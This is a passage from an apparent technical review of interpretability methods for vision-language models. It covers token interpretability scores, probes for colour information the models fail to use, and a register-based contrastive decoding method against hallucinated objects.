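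The 68% figure is probably too high. Only one of five words had to fit, and if each had a 10% chance of fitting by accident, at least one would fit 41% of the time. The judge also accepted words for things elsewhere in the image or only loosely related to it. Both rules apply to all three methods, but LatentLens draws its words from image captions, which are likely to fit some part of a photograph, whereas a full vocabulary includes word fragments and punctuation. Pairing the words with the wrong images would show how often they fit by accident.

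Here too, cosine similarity can make tokens seem less interpretable than they are. In larger models such as Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, only 33% to 35% of tokens seemed interpretable. In November 2026, the researchers traced the low scores to a few stored states that were the nearest neighbour of most image tokens, whatever the image showed. They removed these hubs by subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, separately for image tokens and caption words. About 50% to 80% of tokens were then interpretable across the layers.

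Esmaeilkhani and Latecki found that logit-lens maps often fail on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and attributed this to the mixing of image and text information. That is unlikely when the question comes after the image, because the causal mask prevents information in the question from reaching the image tokens. A simpler explanation is that the model was never trained to predict words from the final states of image tokens. They added a loss that trains the final state of each patch to predict an object's name if the patch is inside that object's labelled box, and not to predict it otherwise. The maps became much sharper, but they describe the retrained model and can't explain the original model's answers.

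None of these methods shows that the language model uses what the words describe. The LatentLens study didn't test whether its descriptions predict the system's answers.

### Information that the system has but doesn't use

When a vision-language model calls a red traffic light green, either the image tokens lacked the colour information or the language model failed to use it. Veikherman and colleagues estimated how often each failure happens in LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using questions about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs.

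The VELens probe applies the logit lens to the patches inside the object's box but ranks the candidate answers only against one another. If "red" comes 900th in the whole vocabulary but ahead of six of the seven other colours, its score is 6/7. The probe can therefore find evidence in a model where the top-ranked word would be useless. A small classifier combines the scores from all layers. This classifier and an attention-based test for the object itself together separated right from wrong candidates with an area under the curve of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

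Among wrong answers, the probe found evidence for the correct one in 84.4% of cases for LLaVA and 70.0% for Qwen. A probe can be fooled, so the researchers also derived bounds. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors in which the information was present, and $n$ the chance that the probe reports nothing when there really is nothing. The share of errors where it reports nothing must be at least $(1-\mu)\,n$, which gives

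$$\mu \ge 1-\frac{P(\text{probe finds nothing})}{n}.$$

Nobody can observe $n$ directly, so the researchers replaced it with the rate at which the probe found nothing after they added 30% noise to the object. They assumed that the true $n$ is at least as high. The lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. The LLaVA bound implies that the probe found nothing in about 69% of that model's noisy cases.

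The assumption could fail for objects with a typical colour. If the encoder's output encodes a banana but not its colour, "yellow" may still rank highly because the words "banana" and "yellow" go together. Noise hides the banana as well as its colour, so the probe can't use this association, and the noisy images would make it look more reliable than it is. The probe's task is also easier than the model's, since the probe receives the object's box and a short list of answers.

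Raising attention to the object's box in every layer corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. This difference supports the general picture, but three quarters of the errors with supposedly usable evidence remained. Finding the object may be only one of several steps that go wrong.

### Registers against hallucination

Some wrong answers name objects that aren't in the picture. Contrastive decoding tries to reduce these errors by running a second, deliberately impaired version of the model and subtracting part of its prediction from the original model's. *YARD* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) built the impaired version with test-time registers, which hold rough information about the image but little local detail.

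Both versions share the language model's first ten layers. After that, one keeps all the image tokens while the other keeps only the registers and the text. If $\ell^c$ and $\ell^d$ are their logits for the next word, the system uses

$$\ell = (1+\alpha)\,\ell^c-\alpha\,\ell^d.$$

Suppose $\alpha=1$, and the full version gives "bus" a logit of 5 and "boy" a logit of 4, while the impaired one gives them 2 and 4. The subtraction raises "bus" to 8 but leaves "boy" at 4. A boy near a school bus is plausible from the general scene, so the impaired version predicts "boy" as strongly as the full one does.

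On LLaVA-1.5-7B, YARD reduced the share of descriptions containing an invented object from 27.0% to 19.7% and raised accuracy on POPE from 83.9% to 86.1%. Contrastive decoding with an impaired version that had no image tokens lowered that share to 21.7%, so contrastive decoding accounts for most of the improvement and the registers for about two points. Replacing the registers with averaged image features gave 23.7%, which suggests that registers hold something more useful than an average. On AMBER, another test of descriptions, two older methods produced fewer responses with hallucinations than YARD did.

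### Which findings about the encoder still apply

If the encoder stays frozen, as in LLaVA-1.5, the features and circuits found in it remain, up to the layer that the system takes its tokens from. Training changes Qwen2.5-VL's encoder along with its language model, so researchers have to recheck results from an earlier version of that encoder, starting with whether an old SAE still reconstructs its states.

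Results about the class token need more care, because LLaVA drops it. A head that pushes CLIP's class token towards "zebra" in the last layer has no effect on LLaVA, even if the attribution was faithful for CLIP. It is less clear whether the circuits for misleading writing affect LLaVA. Their early parts also act on patches, which reach the language model, but the tests measured only the effect on CLIP's match with a caption.

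Evidence that a detail is missing from the encoder's output applies to the full model better than evidence that it is present. If the detail is missing, the language model can't recover it. A failed linear probe doesn't prove that it is missing, though, because the connector isn't linear and may use information that the probe can't read. A successful probe shows only that the encoder's output contains the detail. The connector may still discard it, or the question's tokens may never attend to it.

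Activation patching can test this directly. A researcher could run the encoder on a photograph of a red traffic light and on a copy with the light changed to green, then swap the image tokens just after the connector. The encoder may already have copied the colour to other patches, so swapping only the tokens on the light, and then only the rest, would show which of them the answer depends on.
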